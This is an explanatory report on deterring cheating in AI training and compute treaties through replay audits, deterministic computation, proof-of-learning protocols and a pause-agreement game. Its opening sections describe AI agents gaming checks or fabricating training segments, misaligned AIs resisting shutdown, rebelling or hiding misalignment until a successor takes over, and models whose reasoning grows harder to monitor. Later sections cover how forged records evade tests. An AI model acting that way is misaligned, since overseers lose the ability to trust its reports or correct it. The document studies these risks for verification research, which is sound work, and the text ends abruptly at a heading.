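Operators increasingly delegate technical work to AI agents that can run programs and change settings. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical check, which would hide the evidence that something was wrong. An agent in charge of a training run might likewise fabricate segments to make the run finish, without any human intending to cheat.

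A violator may not care about getting caught. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. If such an AI stays under human control and acts on its own goals, its developers will probably modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. If the penalty *F* is zero, the probability of detection must be 100% to deter it.

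DeBardeleben argues that today's systems have no career or reputation to protect, and that people and institutions bear the consequences of their actions instead. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default. Both works warn against giving AI such interests to make punishment effective, since an AI that wants to keep operating might resist shutdown. Punishing a system through training also carries a risk. In experiments cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) in *Deviant Machines*, penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor.

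More capable systems might remove the threat instead of responding to it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes from a simplified model that a misaligned AI will generally try to eliminate the risk that humans shut it down. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that sanctions, legal liability and even force may not work against an AI that has escaped human control and can copy itself.

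Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that economic deterrence suits some machines better than people because a machine can be built to maximise expected utility consistently. In their example, a trading agent earns 10 units by manipulating a market, or 8 if it is detected, and 2 by trading honestly. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation is worth 9.6 on average. A sanction of 100 units lowers that to −10.4, so the agent trades honestly. By the same arithmetic, any sanction above 38 would be enough. But this works only if the developer has built the agent to count the sanction as a loss, and Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that such agents are still rare.

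Forethought proposes giving AIs something to lose by paying them to cooperate and training them to be risk-averse about resources. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of the universe's resources as payment. A highly risk-averse AI, with *u* = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup> for wealth *w* in dollars, would accept about $394, even if it thought humans had only a 51% chance of paying. Its utility can never exceed 1, so it values a vast prize only slightly more than a few hundred dollars.

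If the same AI could gain a vast prize by fabricating 20 segments, a large enough payment would deter it as long as it thought payment more likely than escaping detection. It would have to believe the promise of payment was more than 40% likely to be kept at a 5% replay rate, and more than 83% likely at a 1% rate. Forethought expects that training could produce only a rough version of these preferences, and that payments would not restrain an AI almost certain of success.

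The risk of detection might restrain a misaligned AI for a while, even without payment. In a fictional scenario in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an early model never tries to take over because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. Its developers therefore never discover that it is misaligned, and they deploy a more capable successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

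Several of these sources place the legal consequences on people. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law treats only humans as punishable, including those who fail to give an AI agent a mechanism for complying with the law. DeBardeleben wants separate systems to propose, approve and audit an agent's actions. Replay could serve as one such audit whether or not the risk of exposure deters the agent. But if it does not, the inspector must accept the violations that the sample misses.

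### How much a wide margin can cover

A simple model may be good enough if the inspector leaves a wide margin above the threshold. With gain and penalty both at $100 million, replaying 10% of the run instead of 3.8% costs about $2.5 million more and raises *p* to 85%. That would deter an operator that could gain up to $560 million, one that would lose its lead by complying, or one that believes the replay rate is only 5%. It would even deter the manager with $200,000 at stake, but only narrowly.

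Errors can add up, however. An operator that would lose its lead by complying and also believes the rate is 5% expects a 60% chance of exposure. That is below the 64% needed to deter it, so it cheats. No rate, however high, deters an AI with nothing to lose.

A 10% replay rate is also far too low to deter an operator that can plant a backdoor worth $100 million in a single segment. The inspector would have to replay 56% of the run, and a heavier penalty or a separate test for backdoors would probably cost less.

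## Models of AI agreements with numbers put in

The calculations so far concern one operator and one training run. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to two countries that agree to pause AI development, and calculates how long the pause could last before cheating became worthwhile. The paper is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

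### Four payoffs

The game has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each either keeps the pause or secretly advances. Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out alone. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. An AI catastrophe would destroy both kinds of value. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

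| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring changes this if a country restarts its own programme when it discovers the other's secret advance in time, because the cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

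Relative to compliance, the gain *G* is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and the penalty *F* is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The deterrence threshold *G*/(*G* + *F*) is therefore 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

The penalty for cheating in this game is the return to a race. Negotiators cannot raise it in the treaty, as they could a fine. But the threat is credible, because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

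### Deterring a breakout without stopping it

A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout by a government that weighs the payoffs as the model assumes. But a government that overestimates its chances, or values control more highly than its rival believes, may well try anyway, and it would succeed 68% of the time. A state can tolerate some unpaid taxes, but a single breakout could decide which country controls the most powerful AI.

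Preventing a successful breakout takes far more monitoring than deterring the attempt. Gan measures monitoring by its intensity *m*, the average number of findings per month while a country is cheating. If the other country has *w* months in which to respond, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. At the start of the pause *w* is 12 months, so a 32% chance of a timely finding requires an intensity of 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would require six times that intensity.

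Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring, so the heavier monitoring would cost it 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Even if both countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. If monitoring cost half as much, the same spending would reduce this to 26%.

### Why the response window shrinks

In this model, finding a violation is useless once the follower has overtaken the paused leader. Cankaya likewise notes, in a footnote to the draft on compute verification, that deterrence works only if the consequences come in time.

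The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81% of its initial progress comes from techniques that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to copy as it catches up.

A pause stops research on more capable models, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later makes the same progress in less time, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

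| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Chance of timely detection at the initial intensity | Cost of the monitoring needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 32% | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 28% | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 24% | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 20% | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 17% | 1.80 | 0.70 |

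As the response window shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, which is enough only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

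If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the planned 36-month pause, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

Slow responses also shorten the agreement. If a country needs one month to restart its programme, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the last date moves to month 10.9. Investigating whether an alarm is genuine would delay the response further, so the staged investigation that Cankaya wants would have to reach a conclusion within weeks.

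Rivals that are closer to each other have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper. The countries can also extend the agreement by making cooperation more valuable. If both commit to the same safety research and verify it, the last date moves to month 25.5.

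Replaying a small sample of segments could supply some of this monitoring. The inspector needs about a 3% chance of exposing the cheat each month at the start, and 6.5% by month 24. If a country hid its secret work by fabricating 20 of the 10,000 segments it declared each month, replaying 18 segments a month would be enough at first, and 37 by month 24. But a country planning a breakout would more likely use undeclared chips, which replay cannot detect. Most of the cost of monitoring would then come from searching for hidden data centres.

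### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates are sensitive to these choices. In the simulation behind the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. If these figures replace the 40% and 10% that Gan chose, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough that the threat becomes credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

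The model also counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory. In the simulation, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, after the pause ends. Advancing secretly therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it before the leader recovers.

Even when monitoring is sufficient and affordable, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The calculation shows when an agreement could hold, but the two governments would still have to trust each other enough to choose it.

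The model also assumes that every finding is true. If there is instead a 10% chance that a false finding ends an honest pause and restarts the race, cooperation gains each country 1.35 instead of 1.5, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to about month 16. This assumes that cheats face the same false findings. If only honest countries face them, as in Avenhaus's treaty game, the threshold also rises to 39% and the agreement lasts only until about month 8.

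### How many checks rule out how much cheating

Gan assigns a value to findings but does not describe how inspectors would obtain them. Technical proposals from 2026 calculate how likely a sample is to include a violation, but mostly leave out what the violator stands to gain.

Cankaya's draft includes a table of this kind. If a share *f* of all items breaks the rules and a check always detects a violation, *n* random checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

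| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of items break the rules | Chance if 0.1% do | Largest share of violations consistent with a clean sample (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

These figures hardly depend on the total number of items, so sampling takes very little computing power when the work being checked is inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. The operator would use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that reveals neither the model nor the data, to prove that it had processed a sample of the requests correctly. A chip takes about 13 minutes to produce one such proof for a fairly small language model. A hundred chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could therefore check about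 11,000 requests a day. If none of those checks failed, an inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

But 0.028% of 17 billion is still 4.8 million requests. An operator that misused 1,000 requests a day would have a 0.06% chance of getting caught each day, and the penalty would have to be about 1,600 times the day's gain to deter it. Sampling on this scale works against an operator that runs a forbidden model for millions of users, but it offers almost no protection if a few forbidden requests can do serious harm.

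Training has far fewer items to sample from than inference. An inspector would have to replay about a quarter of a 10,000-segment run to be 95% sure of catching an operator that fabricated 0.1% of it. Cankaya suggests checking inference first and relying on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

Plan A also checks inference to prevent secret training. Some data centres would be allowed to run models but not to train them. Plan A proposes removing the fast network links between their racks, wiping their memory at intervals and replaying a sample of the traffic that passes in and out. If the inspector replays one computation in a thousand, an operator can run about 700 forbidden ones before it will probably be caught. That would be far too few for a large training run if the rules also cap the computing each request may use.

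*Trusting What You Cannot See* covers both fine-tuning and inference. Its example of a 1% sample with a 65% chance of detection assumes that the customer picks blocks at random. The customer can raise the chance of detection considerably by checking the blocks where a particular kind of cheating has to happen. If the provider poisons a tenth of the training data for an eight-billion-parameter language model, checking 20% of all blocks at random catches the poisoning 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks, but only ones that take in data, catches it 98% of the time.

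This advantage depends on the provider not knowing what the customer will check. A provider that expected checks on the data could alter the model's weights instead. If it changed a tenth of the weights at a single step, a customer who checked half the blocks at random would catch it only half the time. An inspector that announces its policy in advance, as inspector leadership requires, would have to check for both kinds of cheating.

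Neither source calculates the violator's payoff. Cankaya states the deterrence rule without figures for the gain or the penalty. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that a single detection permanently destroys trust and that this is a powerful deterrent. That is plausible for a cloud company with many competitors, but less so for a supplier that customers cannot easily replace.

### Paying strangers to train a model

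Designers of blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by strangers, have had to focus on what a cheat stands to gain. In Bitcoin, computers earn the right to add records by solving puzzles that have no other use. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that the computers train AI models instead. Earlier methods of proving honest training had failed against attackers who exploited the tolerance, so the new protocol has the more modest aim of making cheating unprofitable, even if some of it goes undetected.

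The basic protocol is a form of replay, with segments called stages. It fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so that a checker should be able to reproduce the result exactly. The trainer receives the reward if every checked stage matches, and otherwise loses the reward and any deposit it has paid.

Suppose the training costs $10 million and the reward is $20 million. A trainer that skips a tenth of the stages saves $1 million. Even if the checker recomputes only one stage, it has a 10% chance of picking a skipped one, so the trainer loses $2 million of its reward on average. Skipping half the stages saves $5 million but loses $10 million of the reward on average. However much the trainer skips, the expected loss is twice the saving, so cheating doesn't pay even without a deposit.

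One check is enough here because the trainer can gain only by saving computing time, so small violations bring small gains. Even 50 checks would not deter a trainer that could earn $5 million by planting a backdoor in one of 1,000 stages, because it would have only a 5% chance of losing the $20 million reward, an average loss of $1 million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may profit from an incorrect model and suggest adding tests for anomalies then.

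Cheating is more tempting when several trainers work on the same task and only the first to finish gets paid, because skipping stages also improves the chance of winning. Zhao and colleagues prove that with a deposit comparable to the reward, the number of checks needed stays constant however many stages the run has. Without a deposit, the number grows, but only with the logarithm of the number of stages.

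Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, object that such a race wastes the work of every trainer except the winner. In their system, trainers can work on different tasks, and each piece of training brings a chance to add records to the ledger and earn a reward. This also removes the incentive to cheat to finish first. They also object that people who examine the ledger later cannot repeat the 2024 protocol's checks and have to trust the original checkers.

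In *PoGO* (2025), another blockchain protocol for training, a trainer that refuses to hand over data loses its deposit, as if it had published false results. Otherwise, a cheat could avoid the penalty by withholding the evidence. Su and colleagues, whose system for outsourced training also relies on deposits, add the condition that the chance of detecting a cheat must exceed the chance of rejecting honest work. A provider that is equally likely to lose its deposit whether or not it cheats has no reason to do the work properly.

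### Checkers who never find cheating

If these protocols work, they create the same problem as an inspector who has no binding commitment. Checkers who find no cheating can save money by approving every run without looking, which Zhao and colleagues call the "Verifier's Dilemma". They prove that if a checker can report only success or failure, and checking costs anything, there is no equilibrium in which both sides are always honest.

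Paying checkers for each cheat they catch does not help, because they earn nothing from it when no one cheats. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking inference, challengers and checkers share the deposit of an operator that gets caught. The system can also use customers' fees to pay small bounties for routine audits, which gives checkers some income when every operator is honest. But a checker could collect a flat fee without checking anything.

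Zhao and colleagues solve this by giving checkers something to find in every honest run. The trainer secretly marks some stages as "flags" by training them with one of two alternative sets of random choices. These stages are still valid training, so they don't damage the model. A checker can reliably tell whether a stage is a flag, and of which type, only by recomputing it. The checker earns money for reporting flags correctly and loses money for a wrong answer.

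The flags make cheating harder to detect, because a trainer can claim that a fabricated stage is a flag. A checker who recomputes that stage has a 50% chance of naming the same type of flag as the trainer, so a checked fake goes undetected half the time. The full protocol uses five checkers and requires at least three to agree. If two of the five collude with the trainer, the chance of exposing a checked fake falls from 1/2 to 1/8, and the protocol needs four times as many checks.

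In tests with small image classifiers, each checker recomputed 50 of 1,000 stages, a fifth of which were flags. This caught almost every partly fabricated run. Checking an honest run took each of the five checkers 6.1% of the training time, so together they used about 30% as much computing time as training did. In a separate calculation without flags, a checker earned most by checking nothing if every run was honest. Even when many runs were one-tenth fabricated, recomputing 20 to 30 stages was enough to spot most of them, so checkers had little reason to recompute all 50.

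*VeriLLM* (2025), another system for checking inference, uses two different remedies. Each checker must commit to its full result before it learns which parts to reveal, so it cannot compute only those parts. The system also disguises checks as ordinary customer requests, so the computers that handle them cannot save their effort for real customers. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that most members of the checking committee follow the rules, although they also assume that participants care only about their own payoff.

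Flags could also help make a treaty inspector's announced replay rate believable, by showing whether the inspector had replayed the segments picked in a public draw. If the operator secretly flagged 20% of its segments and revealed the list after the audit, an inspector who had replayed 500 segments should have identified about 100 flags. An inspector who had replayed only 250 of those segments would have found about 50 flags and had to guess the rest.

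## Measured error rates of replay

The running example assumes, with invented figures, that a comparison catches a fabricated segment nine times in ten and fails an honest one once in a thousand. Experiments on real chips suggest that an inspector with the right records can reproduce an inference computation exactly, so honest work need not fail. Exact replay has also worked for training, but on models far smaller than the largest ones and sometimes with a large slowdown.

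### Why two honest computations differ

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts, add the parts in parallel and round at every stage.

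The order of addition depends partly on the type of chip, because the number of products that matrix-multiplication circuits add at a time varies between designs. It also depends on the software. In Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the chip tested.

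Batch size, the number of inputs a chip processes together, can change a model's output because the software picks different routines for different sizes. On a busy server, batch size changes from moment to moment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt through a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers.

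Most of these differences only look random. The same chip type, software and batch size normally give the same result every time. The main exception is "atomic" addition, in which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so once two runs differ in a single digit, they compute different corrections and their weights move further apart. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The finished models classified 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% of test images correctly. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns of one configuration finished as much as 0.02 nats apart (a nat is a unit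 of training loss), and rounding could determine whether some less stable runs stalled.

### Inference: a statistical test or an exact match

Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that tolerates rounding differences. The inspector runs a finished answer through the declared model using the provider's random seed. At each token (a word or part of a word), the inspector measures how far the answer's token scores below the model's top-scoring token. When the provider is honest, the two computations agree on more than 98% of tokens, so the test averages this gap over many tokens to tell cheating from rounding.

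The experiments covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and used about a million tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, and the test allowed at most 1% of honest batches to fail. The table shows roughly how many tokens the test needed to detect each deviation.

| Deviation from the declared settings | Two 8-billion-parameter models | 30-billion-parameter model, mixed honest chips |
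|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Temperature (randomness of word choice) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

When the inspector used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change in the largest model. A second test, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, needed about two to four tokens to detect 4-bit weights. This test requires the provider to record those values while producing the answer.

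The inspector also has to decide which differences to accept as legitimate. With the 30-billion-parameter model, one legitimate software package differed from the others about as much as a deliberate reduction in the precision of the model's working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main analysis. Including it would have widened the tolerance enough to hide the reduction.

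If each replay had a 1% false-alarm rate, the running example's audit of 500 replays would raise an alarm in 99.3% of honest runs. Pooling all the evidence into one test would keep the false-alarm probability at 1% for the whole audit, but a few bad segments among hundreds of honest ones would barely change the average. Pooled tests are therefore better at catching a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model for everyone than an operator that fabricates 0.2% of a run.

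Cankaya avoids the tolerance by recording the conditions that affect the rounding, including the exact weights and the batch size at each pass through the model. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit for every model tested except Kimi-K2-Thinking, which used a routine with atomic addition to unpack its compressed weights. The tests covered models from several developers, including some with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

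The inspector may not need the same chips as the original run. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, its results exactly matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For another part, all 71 million values checked were identical. The program does not yet cover a few proprietary routines that newer chips sometimes use for short inputs, or mixture-of-experts models, the design behind most frontier systems.

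An operator can instead use software whose results do not depend on batch size. Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Cankaya estimates that such software reduces throughput by about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss at about 61.5% for the first version and 34% after another team improved it. Cankaya's approach of recording the batch size avoids this loss because it adds only one number per pass.

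### Training with a tolerance

Choi and colleagues tested their checks in 2023 on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published models with up to a billion parameters. They trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on four A40 chips and saved its state every 1,000 steps. Their replay test, much like Nguyen and colleagues', measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved.

Because replay takes a lot of computing, a less demanding test was used first to find suspicious segments. A model temporarily does better on data it has just been trained on, so an inspector can check for this improvement on the data declared for each segment. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training. The test could distinguish honest segments from ones in which the operator had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

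The memory test could not find data that the operator had added without declaring it. Even when a segment contained 50% more data than declared, its result looked normal, because the inspector doesn't know which extra data to test. But the weights did move noticeably further in that segment. Adding only 5% more data from a different source, the code-sharing site GitHub, had a similar effect. An inspector could replay segments with such jumps, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that both tests would miss a modest addition to a few segments, as well as small direct changes to the weights that could plant a backdoor.

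These experiments do not supply the two error rates the theory needs. Choi and colleagues repeated the data-addition test with four random seeds, enough to see a large jump but not to tell whether honest segments fail once in a hundred times or once in a million. The miss rate also depends on what the operator changed, so the 0.9 in the running example would have to be lower for a small addition than for a segment the operator never trained.

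### Training with an exact match

Srivastava and colleagues made two types of chip produce identical training results. The operator and the auditor both compute with extra digits and round after each layer of the model, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The operator logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

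Rounding with the log, unlike rounding alone, gave exact matches between every pair of the three chip types, both for the 23-million-parameter image classifier and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the operator, and replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The rounding log is a bigger obstacle. For GPT-2, it took at least 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 400 billion tokens would need a log of about 14 petabytes, even for such a small model.

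Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) needed no such log in *OPEN-1B* because they fixed the order of every addition in advance. At the computing company Gensyn, they trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about a month. They rewrote the basic operations to give the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and they kept the order of the data the same regardless of the number of chips. Anyone can replay any of the run's 80,957 steps on a single machine and compare the result with a published hash.

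The table shows how much this slowed training on the 48 chips.

| Version | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 | None |
| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| Reproducible, 16-bit numbers | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

The third row is for the actual run. On eight chips, the reproducible 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower than ordinary software. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing overhead by hashing on the chips themselves. They chose 8-bit numbers for speed, but the training loss drifted about 0.2 nats from that of a 16-bit version. This is ten times the largest gap between honest reruns in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*.

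Much of this slowdown comes from requiring the same result on very different machines. An operator that only needs to repeat its own results on its own type of chip can do so with less slowdown. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made its training and inference software deterministic with "minimal performance overhead". It did this to make faults easier to find and training more consistent, rather than to comply with a treaty.

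Other measurements suggest that the slowdown from deterministic computation depends heavily on how well engineers have optimised the software. According to *DASH* (2026), switching on the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the same additions made the affected part of training up to 1.28 times faster.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, is harder to reproduce because it combines training with inference, and the two usually run on different software. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to make their results match to the last bit at close to normal speed. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses the case where training and inference divide work between chips differently. The methods still have restrictions. To reproduce reinforcement learning on a model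 with half a billion parameters, users following the instructions in vLLM's *Reproducibility* must uninstall FlashAttention-3 and set a fixed method for chips to exchange results.

### The dispute over whole training stacks

A reader of Cankaya's draft on compute verification objected in 2026 that exact replay requires every component to be deterministic: the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, every custom routine and the data pipeline. Some vendors do not share the code for this software, and any update could stop the replay from matching the original run. The reader called this a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" that would slow down both honest and forbidden work. Operators would have a reason to move serious work to chips that nobody monitors.

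Cankaya replied that determinism is already normal for inference, that atomic additions are the only true source of randomness, and that DeepSeek's report shows developers moving towards determinism for their own reasons. The reader conceded the point for inference but argued that training is not deterministic by default and that each training step depends on the one before, so an inspector cannot check a sample with little computation.

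The argument about sampling is weak if the operator saves the model's state regularly, since an inspector can start from any saved state. Donaghy and colleagues' run, which saved the state every 100 steps, also shows that a complete pretraining stack can be reproducible, but leaves open whether a frontier developer would accept a 6.7-fold slowdown, which is like losing 85% of the chips. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware.

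DeepSeek's approach could meet that target if the inspector replays segments on the operator's type of chip. A rival state may not trust those chips, but Cankaya's draft suggests pairing them with a simple trusted device. The device gives the chips the starting state and the data, withholds the logged result, and then compares their output with it. Without access to the logged result, the chips can match it only by doing the computation.

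Every new software version could introduce a nondeterministic routine, which someone has to find before it makes an honest run fail an audit. Updates otherwise seem manageable for replay. The operator can keep changing its software between runs, because the inspector needs only an archived copy of the version used for each run.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already compares training runs bit by bit, using a tool described in *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The tool finds the first point at which two runs differ, which has helped engineers diagnose more than twenty faults and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. This is good evidence that exact comparison can work in production. It also shows that honest training runs contain errors, including some from chips that silently return wrong results.

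### What exact replay changes in the running example

With the earlier figures (a gain and penalty of $100 million each, $10 million to clear a false alarm and $4,000 per replay), the inspector needs a 50% chance of detection. An exact comparison catches every fabricated segment the inspector replays and, if the chips make no errors, never fails an honest one.

| Comparison | Replays needed | False-alarm probability | Total cost per honest run |
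|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one replay per segment | 379 | 32% | $4.7 million |
| Tolerance, failed segments replayed again, independent errors | 421 | 0.04% | $1.7 million |
| Exact match | 341 | 0% | $1.4 million |

The number of replays hardly changes, so the savings come almost entirely from false alarms.

Slow deterministic training can easily cost more than these savings. At $4,000 per segment, computing the whole run costs $40 million, so each 1% of extra computing costs the operator $400,000. An exact match saves $3.3 million compared with a single replay under a tolerance, which covers a slowdown of about 8%. DeepSeek's "minimal" overhead might fit within that. A 6.7-fold slowdown would add $228 million, more than twice what the operator could gain by cheating.

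Replaying failed segments again needs no change to the operator's software, and it should work almost as well as an exact match if errors are independent. Cankaya's results suggest that many are not, because a difference in chips or software produces the same mismatch every time.

An exact match also removes the 90% ceiling on detection when an operator uses the same trick in every segment, as long as the trick changes the result of the declared computation. It would still miss hostile code that replays correctly and training on hidden chips.

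Even then, in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an operator that knows the auditor's chip could choose between several permitted roundings and keep the model it likes best. They argue that the operator could not insert a backdoor of its choice this way, because every permitted model comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

### Rates that remain unmeasured

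A short record of replays gives little evidence about the false-alarm rate, even if every replay matched. To be 95% confident that honest segments fail less than once in a thousand times, an inspector needs about 3,000 honest replays without a failure. A 500-replay audit has a false-alarm probability below 1% only if the failure rate is below 0.002%, and confirming that rate with the same confidence takes about 150,000 honest replays without a failure. Cankaya's 71 million identical values do not count as 71 million trials, because they came from the same model and software.

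A public audit of Donaghy and colleagues' model could provide a better estimate. If volunteers replayed all 80,957 steps and found no mismatch, the failure rate per step would be below about 0.004%, with 95% confidence. An audit of 500 single steps would then have less than a 2% chance of a false alarm. But the estimate would apply to one small model on 48 chips, and the largest runs use thousands of chips and more complicated software.

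Hardware errors may set the lower limit at that scale. If a faulty chip silently corrupted one honest segment in 10,000, an audit of 500 replays would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. A second replay would not clear the alarm, because the error is in the operator's log. Comparing within a tolerance might let through a tiny corruption that an exact comparison would flag.

Inspectors also need failure counts for whole runs, because errors may cluster. Zhou and colleagues found both faulty chips and timing faults in software routines, and a fault in a routine could affect many segments of the same run.

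Researchers know least about operators that adapt to the check. Researchers have forged training records that passed early tolerance-based checks. Later checks, including Choi and colleagues', block the published forgery methods, but Choi and colleagues do not claim to have covered every attack. Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider could defeat a simpler statistical test by adjusting its output until the average score looked normal. Their own test withstood that adjustment, but it was the only one they tried.

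If an operator found a way to lower the chance that a fabricated segment fails replay from 90% to 30%, an audit at a 5% replay rate would catch an operator that fabricated 20 segments only 26% of the time, instead of 60%. The penalty needed to deter the operator would rise from 0.7*G* to 2.8*G*. An inspector that relies on a tolerance should base the replay rate on the best attack that skilled testers can find, with a margin for attacks they miss.

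## Experiments with people: laboratory inspection games and tax audits

The deterrence threshold is calculated for an operator that works out its best choice and makes it. People misjudge odds, learn slowly and sometimes choose badly even when they know the odds. Experiments with laboratory volunteers, taxpayers and small companies give some idea of how much this matters and whether it helps the inspector or the cheat.

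### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

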